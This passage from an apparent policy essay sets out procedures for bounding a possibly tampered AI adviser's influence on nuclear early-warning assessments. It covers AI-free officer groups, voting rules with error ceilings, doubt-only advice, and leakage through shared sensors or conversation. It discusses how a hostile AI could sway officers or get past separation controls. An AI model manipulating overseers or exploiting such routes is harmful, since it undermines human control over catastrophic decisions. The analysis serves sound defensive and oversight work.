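*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of unmasking that ranks every item by its objectivity, its relevance and its power to bias the reader. A warning centre using this ranking would put satellite and radar readings first, human intelligence reports next and A last.

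### Does judging first help?

Recent experiments suggest that judging first gives real but partial protection against bad advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge classroom problems either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Half the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The main analysis of these two groups covered 148 people:

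| Outcome | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied a misleading recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Answered correctly despite a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Answered correctly after a good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of useful advice. When people in the group that judged first received a misleading recommendation, they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3 per cent of trials. A sealed verdict would reveal such a change but would not prevent it.

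Showing the advice first can improve decisions when the AI is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and advice from an AI that was usually right. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, against 82 per cent for those who diagnosed first, a difference that chance could explain. But they scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. A state concerned mainly with ordinary performance might therefore prefer to show the advice first, while one concerned about tampering has more reason to follow Yan's results.

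How readily people revise a recorded judgement varies widely. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. The eight who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's changed only 5 per cent of those the AI disagreed with, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people changed their answer in 44 per cent of disagreements.

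Confidence probably accounts for part of this variation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 per cent of the time when they had been least sure of their own, and 36 per cent when most sure. The analysis covered only 27 people, but the pattern is discouraging because a duty officer with an ambiguous S will almost certainly be unsure.

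The officer should see A whether or not it agrees with J. Kokje's participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. When the AI was wrong, about a quarter of their first answers contained the same mistake, so the software showed them nothing and the mistake stood. Overall, they ended up agreeing with a wrong AI in 2.8 per cent of trials, compared with 2.1 per cent when they saw its answer from the start.

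The AI should never see J. In a sample of Everett's cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 3 per cent of the time when the AI answered first, and 48 per cent of the time when it had the clinician's answer, despite instructions to disregard that answer. An officer would mistake such an echo for independent support.

The procedure needs no extra staff and perhaps a minute of extra time. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in time between judging first and seeing the AI's advice first. Everett's clinicians took 57 seconds longer when they judged first, or 92 seconds longer excluding participants who ignored the instructions. The larger figure is an increase of about 15 per cent, which would add about 70 seconds to an eight-minute decision.

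Supervisors can detect some failures from the records. If officers nearly always enter "cannot tell", they are probably waiting for the AI. If their sealed verdicts are less accurate than those of colleagues who never receive AI advice, they have started to treat the first entry as a formality. The form should still offer "cannot tell", because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admit ignorance less often once they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong.

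### Keeping a group free of AI material

A sealed verdict goes out of date when new sensor data arrive, and only somebody who has not read A can judge those data free of its influence. A warning centre could provide for this by keeping a whole group of officers away from AI material:

1. Every group receives S, but only the informed group receives A.
2. The groups work in separate rooms, with no shared log, telephone line or supervisor.
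3. Each group seals its verdict by a fixed time.
4. Software that follows a fixed rule combines the verdicts.

Suppose that each AI-free group confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 and misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and that the AI completely controls the informed group's vote. The second assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, because people often follow AI advice that is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted them 61 per cent of the time when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82 per cent of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

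The limits then depend on the voting rule:

| Rule for confirming an attack | Most wrong confirmations the AI can cause | Most missed attacks the AI can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI-free group and the informed group must both confirm | 0.1% | 100% |
| Either of those groups is enough | 100% | 5% |
| Two of three groups must confirm, and two of the three are AI-free | 0.2% | 10% |

If both groups must agree, the AI can get a false alarm confirmed only when the AI-free group also confirms it, which that group does for only 0.1 per cent of false alarms. But the AI can block every valid confirmation by voting against it. If one group's confirmation is enough, the AI can confirm any false alarm by itself, but it can make the centre miss an attack only if the AI-free group also misses it.

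A better decision rule would not help a centre with only one AI-free group. If the AI's vote can affect the result at all, it must do so either when that group confirms, which lets the AI block valid confirmations, or when the group doesn't, which lets the AI create false ones.

A second AI-free group makes it possible to limit both errors. In a false alarm, the AI supplies one vote for confirmation and needs one more, so at least one AI-free group has to make a mistake. The chance of that is at most

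0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%.

In a real attack, the AI votes against confirmation, and the centre misses the attack if either AI-free group does. The chance of that is at most

5% + 5% = 10%.

Adding the rates gives a ceiling even if the two groups tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the ceilings are slightly lower, at 0.1999 per cent and 9.75 per cent. The informed group's behaviour doesn't enter the calculation, so the ceilings hold for any language model, however persuasive.

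In effect, the rule lets the AI choose how many AI-free groups have to confirm, one if it votes in favour and two if it votes against. A state that would accept either requirement in a centre without AI can safely let the AI choose between them.

The arrangement also lets the state benefit from good advice. Suppose that the informed group, with an honest adviser, wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 and misses 1 per cent of real attacks. If all three groups err independently, the vote misses about 0.35 per cent of attacks, compared with 5 per cent for one AI-free group alone. With a hostile adviser, the vote's error rate can be up to twice that of the single group, a risk the state accepts in return for far fewer errors when the adviser is honest.

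### Where the vote gives little protection

A limit on average errors is not a limit on influence for every sensor report. The AI's vote decides the outcome whenever the two AI-free groups disagree, which is rare for clear reports but common for ambiguous ones. If each AI-free group independently confirms with probability p, they disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

With an ambiguous S and p = 0.3, the AI-free groups split with probability 0.42. The AI could therefore change the outcome in 42 per cent of such alerts, only slightly below its influence of 0.45 over the lone duty officer. If the AI swayed the informed group only as much as it had swayed that officer, its influence would fall to 0.45 × 0.42, or about 0.19. A state can't get a much lower figure for ambiguous reports by adjusting the vote, because the AI can affect the outcome only when the AI-free groups split.

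More groups help only if they make different mistakes. With four AI-free groups, one informed group and a rule that three of the five must confirm, the worst miss rate is 1.4 per cent if the groups make mistakes independently. It is still 10 per cent if their misses always come in pairs, as they might if officers trained together or used the same faulty display.

Separation requires many officers. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes about five officers, allowing for leave and training. Two AI-free groups with two posts each would need about 20 officers, all of whom must also avoid AI-derived intelligence before their shifts. The groups work in parallel, so the vote takes as long as the slowest required verdict.

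The centre can test the separation between groups by randomising the AI's messages to the informed group during exercises. If the AI-free groups' verdicts vary with those messages, material is leaking to them. Another warning sign is if AI-free groups make the same mistakes in the same alerts far more often than they did in earlier tests.

### Which error to tolerate

Requiring the groups to agree protects the "never" half of surety but weakens the "always" half. Letting either group confirm does the reverse, and the two-of-three vote weakens both halves slightly.

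Warning staff already balance speed against certainty. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted US Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which later rules may have replaced. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, the instruction puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports, because commanders have little time to react. For strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear response, it requires unambiguous information and allows little error. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them.

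The reason to protect "always" is deterrence. Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* traces deterrence to a credible guarantee that US forces can strike under any circumstances. An adversary who had tampered with the AI and knew that its vote could block every confirmation would have less reason to believe that guarantee.

A state that misses a warning may still be able to respond, however. The American network that Hayes describes also has sensors that report nuclear detonations, and a state with submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. Such a state can reasonably tolerate far more missed confirmations than wrong ones, since a wrong one could start the war. A state whose missiles would not survive a first strike faces a harder choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* warns of "use it or lose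 it" pressure on leaders in a crisis, and that pressure is the strongest reason a vulnerable state might have to let a single group confirm.

### Letting the AI only raise doubts

A state that cares most about false alarms could let the AI argue against confirmation but never for it. Write p₀(S) for the probability that an AI-free group would confirm after reading S alone. Advice is one-directional if

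p(S, a) ≤ p₀(S) for every S and every message a.

No message can then raise the chance of confirmation above what it would have been without the AI, so wrong confirmations stay at or below 0.1 per cent. The inequality does not limit how far a message can lower that chance, so it protects "never" completely but gives "always" no protection. The rule that both groups must agree has this property, which is why it lets the AI block every valid confirmation.

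Telling the duty officer to use A only as a source of doubts would not make the advice one-directional, because the officer would also learn from the AI's silence. Suppose the AI raises a doubt in 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real attacks. An officer who starts with a 10 per cent probability of an attack and hears no doubt should raise that probability to 50 per cent, because silence is nine times as likely in a real attack. Kahn and colleagues describe a related habit, in which people fail to act because an automated system has not issued an alert. Here the officer would instead act, confirming because the AI had raised no doubt.

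The procedure therefore has to keep both the doubts and their absence away from anyone who judges S. Two AI-free groups make this possible, without an informed group:

1. Both groups judge S separately and seal their verdicts.
2. A clerk opens the first group's verdict. If it is "not confirmed", that is the decision until new sensor data arrive.
3. If it is "confirmed", the clerk checks whether the AI has raised a doubt. If it hasn't, the confirmation stands.
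4. If it has, the clerk opens the second group's verdict, and the confirmation stands only if that group also confirmed.

Every confirmation needs the first group's agreement, so wrong confirmations can't exceed 0.1% whatever the AI does. The worst it can do in a real attack is call for the second verdict every time, which limits misses to 5% + 5% = 10%. Compared with the two-of-three vote, the ceiling on wrong confirmations is lower, the ceiling on misses is the same, and there is one group fewer to staff. Because both groups work from the start, a doubt adds only the time it takes to open a second envelope.

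The drawback is that the AI cannot correct the first group's mistake when that group misses an attack. Even a perfect adviser would leave the miss rate at 5 per cent, whereas the two-of-three vote could lower it to about 0.35 per cent. But an honest AI that raised a doubt in 99 per cent of false alarms would reduce wrong confirmations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000, if the groups err independently and the AI's doubts are unrelated to their mistakes.

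A doubt that is only displayed on a screen may have no effect. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In the clerk's procedure, a doubt automatically triggers the requirement for a second human verdict, whether or not anyone believes it.

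Auditors should look for two signs of failure. If the AI raises doubts about almost every alert, the centre is in effect requiring both groups to confirm, which has a higher miss rate. If officers in exercises give "the AI hasn't objected" as a reason for confirming, they have found out that it raised no doubts, and wrong confirmations may exceed the ceiling.

### Machine learning in the shared sensor data

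All these ceilings assume that the AI-free groups are in fact free of AI material. Let c be the share of false alarms in which such material reaches at least one of them. The ceiling on wrong confirmations in the two-of-three vote then becomes

0.2% + c,

because in those alerts the AI may control a second vote as well as the informed group's. If c is 1 per cent, the ceiling is 1.2 per cent, six times the original figure. The same addition applies to missed attacks.

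Shared sensors are the most serious route for this material because they can carry it to every group at once. If a machine-learning tool combines satellite and radar data into one picture and produces a convincing false track, both AI-free groups may confirm it in good faith. Mishra and Reiner expect the use of machine learning in NC3 to grow, so a feed that didn't use it last year may use it now.

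Different parts of a warning system can share equipment. By Hayes's account of the 2011 instruction, the same satellites and control station supplied both regional and strategic warning. American practice provides one safeguard, dual phenomenology, which means looking for evidence of a launch with two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radars. This protects an AI-free group only if the readings reach that group without passing through the same learned model.

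The centre therefore needs a second data path, from the sensors to the AI-free groups, that uses only fixed-rule software. This path would also help meet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's recommendation that early-warning systems still be able to work without AI in case it fails. But it could not be only an emergency backup, because the AI-free groups would need it during every alert.

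### Conversation and missing verdicts

Officers can void a limit by talking to each other, and existing procedures encourage them to talk because commanders need a consistent picture. Hayes describes how the unit that first detects a regional missile launch opens a voice conference. The missile warning centre joins it, passes on a worst-case account along with any information it knows to be false, and polls the participants. If the informed group spoke on such a call before the others had sealed their verdicts, the others could adopt its opinion, leaving one opinion instead of three. The groups can safely confer afterwards, but the recorded votes must stand. Otherwise, an articulate officer who has read A could win over the rest.

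When the deadline is only minutes, the voting rule must also cover groups that haven't answered. Counting a late verdict as "not confirmed" leads to more missed attacks. If each AI-free group misses 5 per cent of attacks and runs late on another 10 per cent, the ceiling on misses rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Counting late verdicts as "confirmed" would lead to more false confirmations. Ignoring a late AI-free group leaves only the other AI-free group and the informed group. The AI can then block every confirmation if the rule still requires two votes, or produce any it likes if one vote is enough.

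Absences are likely in a real attack. The 2011 instruction tells conference organisers to expect no response from some participants, particularly during real events, because they may have more urgent tasks. A centre should therefore include late and absent groups when it measures its miss rates, and keep a spare AI-free group if it can.

AI might relieve some of this pressure. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that using AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. FAS (2025), a meeting summary from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the assumptions about decision time behind AI integration as untested. Even if those assumptions are correct, the AI-free groups could use the extra minutes only if the faster warning reached them without any AI-derived content. Even an alert that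 said only "look at the sensors now" would be a small leak, because its timing would depend on the AI.

Commanders may also suspend a safeguard when they most need it. In peacetime, the 2011 instruction required an operator in the regional warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before releasing a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one. If a warning centre let its commander merge the groups to save time, it would lose its ceilings at that moment, and the error rates it had measured in peacetime would no longer apply to the decision.

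## Writing the claim and checking it

A warning centre's limits on error hold only under certain conditions, such as separate rooms and verdicts that arrive on time. A government that announces the limits should also announce the conditions, but it may prefer to say simply that a human makes the decision.

That sentence is true whether the officer ignores the AI or confirms an attack whenever the AI writes "first strike". It stays true as long as a person signs the form, so an assessor can't learn from it how much the AI affects the decision.

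### A claim that somebody could refute

A defensible claim specifies the component it covers, the property that holds there, the assumptions, the evidence, and what is left to human judgement. The duty officer's centre needs one claim for the launch equipment and another for the attack assessment, because proving that the AI does not affect the launch equipment proves nothing about its influence on the assessment. Suppose the centre uses the two-of-three vote, in which two groups receive no AI material and one does.

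| | Launch equipment | Attack assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | The machines that carry an order, from its entry to its receipt by the crews | The recorded vote, from the arrival of S to the last sealed verdict |
| Property | Given the same orders, the machines do the same thing whatever the AI writes | Whatever the AI writes, the centre wrongly confirms at most 0.2% of false alarms and misses at most 10% of real attacks |
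| Assumptions | The AI's computer has no connection to these machines, and nobody loaded AI-derived settings | No AI material reaches the AI-free groups, they do as well in a crisis as in exercises, and everyone votes on time |
| Evidence | Inspection of the wiring, a log of everything that staff loaded, and a proof wherever software shares a computer | Exercise results for the AI-free groups, a trace of their data back to the sensors, and exercises with randomised AI messages |
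| Left to people | Whether the order is wise | How to read an ambiguous S, and what the head of state does after the vote |

The claim about the attack assessment might read:

> Whatever the language model writes, this centre wrongly confirms at most 0.2 per cent of false alarms and misses at most 10 per cent of real attacks, if the listed assumptions hold. These limits are averages, and the AI may still decide the vote when the sensor report is ambiguous. The limits do not cover decisions after the vote. If the sensor software, the voting procedure or the staffing of the AI-free groups changes, the limits do not apply again until the centre has repeated the relevant tests.

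Officials will probably want to cut the sentence about ambiguous reports. Without it, readers would take 0.2 per cent as the limit on the AI's influence even in the alerts where its influence is greatest.

The claim lapses if a new tool merges radar and satellite data before they reach the AI-free groups, even if the tool's supplier describes it as a routine upgrade. Updating the language model to a new version does not make the claim lapse.

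The claim should also state how confident the centre is in the numbers. The centre has to measure four error rates, since each of the two AI-free groups can wrongly confirm an attack or miss one. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a group that exceeds its limit, the chance of at least one such mistake could be as high as 20 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the centre has to run stricter tests. Showing that a group meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,400 error-free trials instead of 3,000.

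### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can begin with questions that have recognisably bad answers:

| Question | Answer that should fail the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Where does the AI's influence stop? | "It has no role in nuclear launch." |
| Does its advice improve the attack assessment? | "Yes, but it doesn't influence the assessment." |
| What counts as an AI message? | "The text of its reports." |
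| Why do you treat the sensor report as trusted? | "It comes from an approved system." |
| How do you know that A didn't sway the AI-free groups? | "We asked them." |
| How often do you miss real attacks? | "We only measure false alarms." |
| What happens if a verdict is late? | "The commander decides at the time." |
| Who can suspend the procedure, and when did someone last do so? | "Nobody would do that." |
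| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | "We can't think of one." |

Some of these answers are too vague, but the one about improving the assessment is contradictory, because advice can't improve a decision it never changes. "The text of its reports" leaves out when the AI sends a message, when it stays silent and which reports it chooses to show people. An "approved system" may have been approved for its ability to keep secrets, or approved before an update added machine learning.

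The assessor should also test the centre directly. They can pick a brief from last month and ask staff to trace every statement in it back to a sensor or a named person. They can also change the AI's message during an exercise, without telling the AI-free groups, and see whether those groups' verdicts change. The assessor should then ask for the log of rule breaches. If a busy centre has logged none in several years, staff have probably stopped recording them.

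If the centre fails on the attack assessment, its claim about the launch equipment can still be valid. The government should then publish only that claim and should not call it a limit on AI in nuclear decisions.

### What official rules cover

US law on AI and nuclear weapons deals mainly with carrying out a decision after the president has made it. Congress adopted a policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the provision, lists what the use of AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

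The same provision describes AI as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the text, interprets the policy as allowing AI in early warning while people keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A duty officer who always followed A would not violate the policy. It also sets no test and assigns nobody to check compliance.

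FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* surveys the main nuclear provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 and mentions none on AI. The act has a separate group of AI provisions in its title on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, highlights two requirements: a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, and a standard framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses. That framework could cover the duty officer's language model, but assessing a model does not show how officers respond to it.

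The bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

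This provision could be read narrowly, as stopping an AI only from making the launch decision itself, or broadly, as also stopping it from contributing to that decision. Even the broad reading might not protect the attack assessment, because a duty officer who confirms an attack has not decided to launch. The narrow reading seems more likely, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Much of the provision's text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that aims to set a policy on "maximizing autonomy".

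The committee's text also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association says the phrase comes from an existing Pentagon directive and has never had a clear definition. The new text is somewhat more specific, requiring ways to interrupt a system and records of the data and logic it used to choose targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which might include an incident like the one with the Chinese ship.

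Two other proposals come closer to regulating how AI informs a decision. The committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), includes a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". A sourcing rule could help an officer discover that two reports came from the same AI message. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) from Gillibrand's office defines "high-consequence" uses of AI to include anything relating to NC3 and decision support in time-sensitive operations. That definition would cover the duty officer's adviser.

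None of this was law by mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the bill by then, while the Senate's had only passed in committee. An earlier House subcommittee draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has only two sections on nuclear forces, one on a stockpile report and one on a launch site.

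The US military's nuclear surety standards also concern execution. They require measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions and arming or launch without proper orders, and to keep weapons secure. The Air Force has separate safety criteria for software in nuclear weapon systems. A language model that writes assessments for a warning officer is not part of a weapon system, so such criteria would not apply to it even if they covered machine learning in detail.

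The UN General Assembly took a wider view in December 2025, when it adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution calls for human control and oversight. Because NC3 includes warning and decision support, the resolution concerns both informing a decision and carrying it out. But it does not bind states, and a government could satisfy a loose reading of "oversight" by having an officer read the AI's output.

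| Rule | Status | Carrying out the decision | Informing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal year 2025 act, section 1638 | Law | Covered, as a statement of policy | Not limited |
| Fiscal year 2026 act | Law | General AI rules | General AI rules |
| Senate committee's 2027 bill | Not law as of October 2026 | Bans AI from the launch decision | General rules on judgement and sourcing |
| US surety standards | In force | Covered | Not covered |
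| UN resolution of 2025 | Not binding | Covered | Covered in general terms |

### Telling decision-makers where AI was involved

Shanahan proposes a rule that would fill part of this gap. He argues that US leaders should, at a minimum, require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options, because AI used outside NC3 could still influence assessments that shape nuclear decisions. He also wants officials to map the routes by which AI could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to share the results with senior leaders. He urges military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now, because a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

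Disclosure would probably do little for an officer who already has the assessment, because telling people that AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. It is more useful earlier, when staff decide which reports may go to the AI-free groups. The disclosure rule would also have to cover more than nuclear assessments, so an analyst who used a chatbot to study ordinary troop movements would need to disclose that too.

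Herbert Lin offers broader guidance in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Lin sees benefits in uses such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but argues that some risks are inherent in machine learning and can't be removed by better engineering alone. One of the article's five principles is to maintain meaningful human control in nuclear decision-making "processes", a word that can include the steps before the final order. Another is to evaluate AI's risks in the context of the particular nation. This second principle is relevant to the duty officer's case because states differ in how many missed warnings they can tolerate.

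The term "meaningful human control" still needs a test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the term's meaning is unclear when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has shortened decision time so much that people need AI to keep up. The model claim instead gives how often the AI can cause each kind of error.

### A numerical limit instead of a human in the loop

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that promises about human control create a false sense of security, because an officer can trust a faulty AI too much or distrust a sound one. They propose that states instead agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year, and then show that their systems stay below it.

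The idea comes from civil nuclear power. US regulators originally told reactor operators which safety features to install, without calculating how likely each type of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan repeat the commission's comparison with skydiving, in which the regulator requires a parachute to open above 5,000 feet but leaves the choice of mechanism to the manufacturer.

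To check a nuclear command system against such a limit, they suggest an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial failure through each safeguard that might stop it. Their example starts with an AI that hallucinates a threat. Some invented numbers show how the calculation works:

1. The AI reports a threat that doesn't exist once a year.
2. Backup systems fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000.
3. Officers who check the original sensor data fail to notice the error 1 time in 1,000.

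If the two safeguards fail independently, a false threat gets past both about once in a million years. That is still ten times the proposed limit, so the state would need another safeguard. But if the officers use the same AI to help check the data, they might miss half the errors that reach them. The rate would then rise to once in 2,000 years, or 5,000 times the limit.

The event tree therefore depends on the AI's influence over the people doing the checking. Exercises could not confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million per year, so a state would have to multiply several larger probabilities and justify treating them as independent. A structural limit such as the vote's ceiling of 0.2 per cent could serve as one branch of the tree, because it holds whatever the AI writes.

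Saltini and Pan's proposal improves on a promise of human control because a state can't meet a numerical limit just by having an officer present. But a limit on accidental launches covers only the "never" half of surety. A centre that never confirmed an attack would meet it, so the state would also need a limit on missed attacks.

### Do formal labels give false assurance?

Critics can object that labels, proofs and probabilities give false assurance about an organisational problem. People under pressure copy text without its label, talk to members of a group they are supposed to be kept apart from, or let a commander merge the two groups to save time. A government could then cite a proof about its software even though its officers were ignoring the rules.

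Reactor regulators faced a similar problem. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that probability methods are weak at assessing human and organisational factors, including safety culture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore kept some fixed requirements and still required several layers of protection. Earlier regulation that relied only on layers had not worked well enough either.

The objection is a good reason to reject a claim that lists only technical evidence. It is less persuasive against a claim that lists organisational assumptions and gives assessors ways to test them. If the AI-free groups' verdicts change when an assessor changes the AI's message, the separation between the groups has failed, even if the manual requires it. Without labels and separate groups, assessors could not run this test, and conversations that spread the AI's influence would go unnoticed.

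Assumptions like these need regular checks by people who don't run the centre. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how well a state has protected its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants new reviews to take account of AI because AI may undermine assumptions that earlier reviews relied on, for example that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

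A review team would need both nuclear and AI expertise. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The team would also need money and independence. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

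### When the AI's advice is better than the officer's judgement

A limit on an AI's influence can also discard advice that is better than the human judgement the limit protects. In a debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, one side argued for more AI in nuclear decision support. The case for this is serious, because AI can examine more data than a team of officers can in the same few minutes, and it might notice that an apparent attack matches last year's exercise. Saltini and Pan note that General Cotton has pointed to AI's potential to automate data collection and speed up sharing with allies.

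Shanahan accepts that AI will match or exceed people at more national security tasks and that people will always be fallible, but he argues that machines cannot replicate human qualities such as common sense and moral judgement. This seems a weak basis for a limit, because it relies on a prediction about what machines will never be able to do. Moral judgement also matters more to the head of state's choice than to judging whether a missile is in the air.

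Tampering is a better reason. In the earlier comparison with a blank page, the AI's usual advice reduced wrong confirmations from 2 to 1 per cent of false alarms, but an attacker who controlled the AI could raise them to 30 per cent. Let t be the probability that an attacker controls the message during a false alarm. Unrestricted advice then reduces wrong confirmations only if

(1 − t) × 1% + t × 30% < 2%,

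which means that t must be below about 3.4 per cent. For missed attacks, the same calculation with rates of 10, 4 and 50 per cent gives a threshold of about 13 per cent. But an adversary has the strongest reason to tamper with the AI just before attacking, so t could be far higher in a real attack than on an ordinary night.

The state should still measure how its limit affects error rates. It can run the same exercises with unrestricted advice and with the vote, and publish the difference in both error rates alongside the claim. If unrestricted advice does much better, officials have a reason to look for an arrangement that discards less of it. But exercises can't measure t, because it depends on what an adversary is able and willing to do. A state that can't show that t is below these thresholds has good reason to keep its limit, even if the AI outperforms its officers in every exercise.
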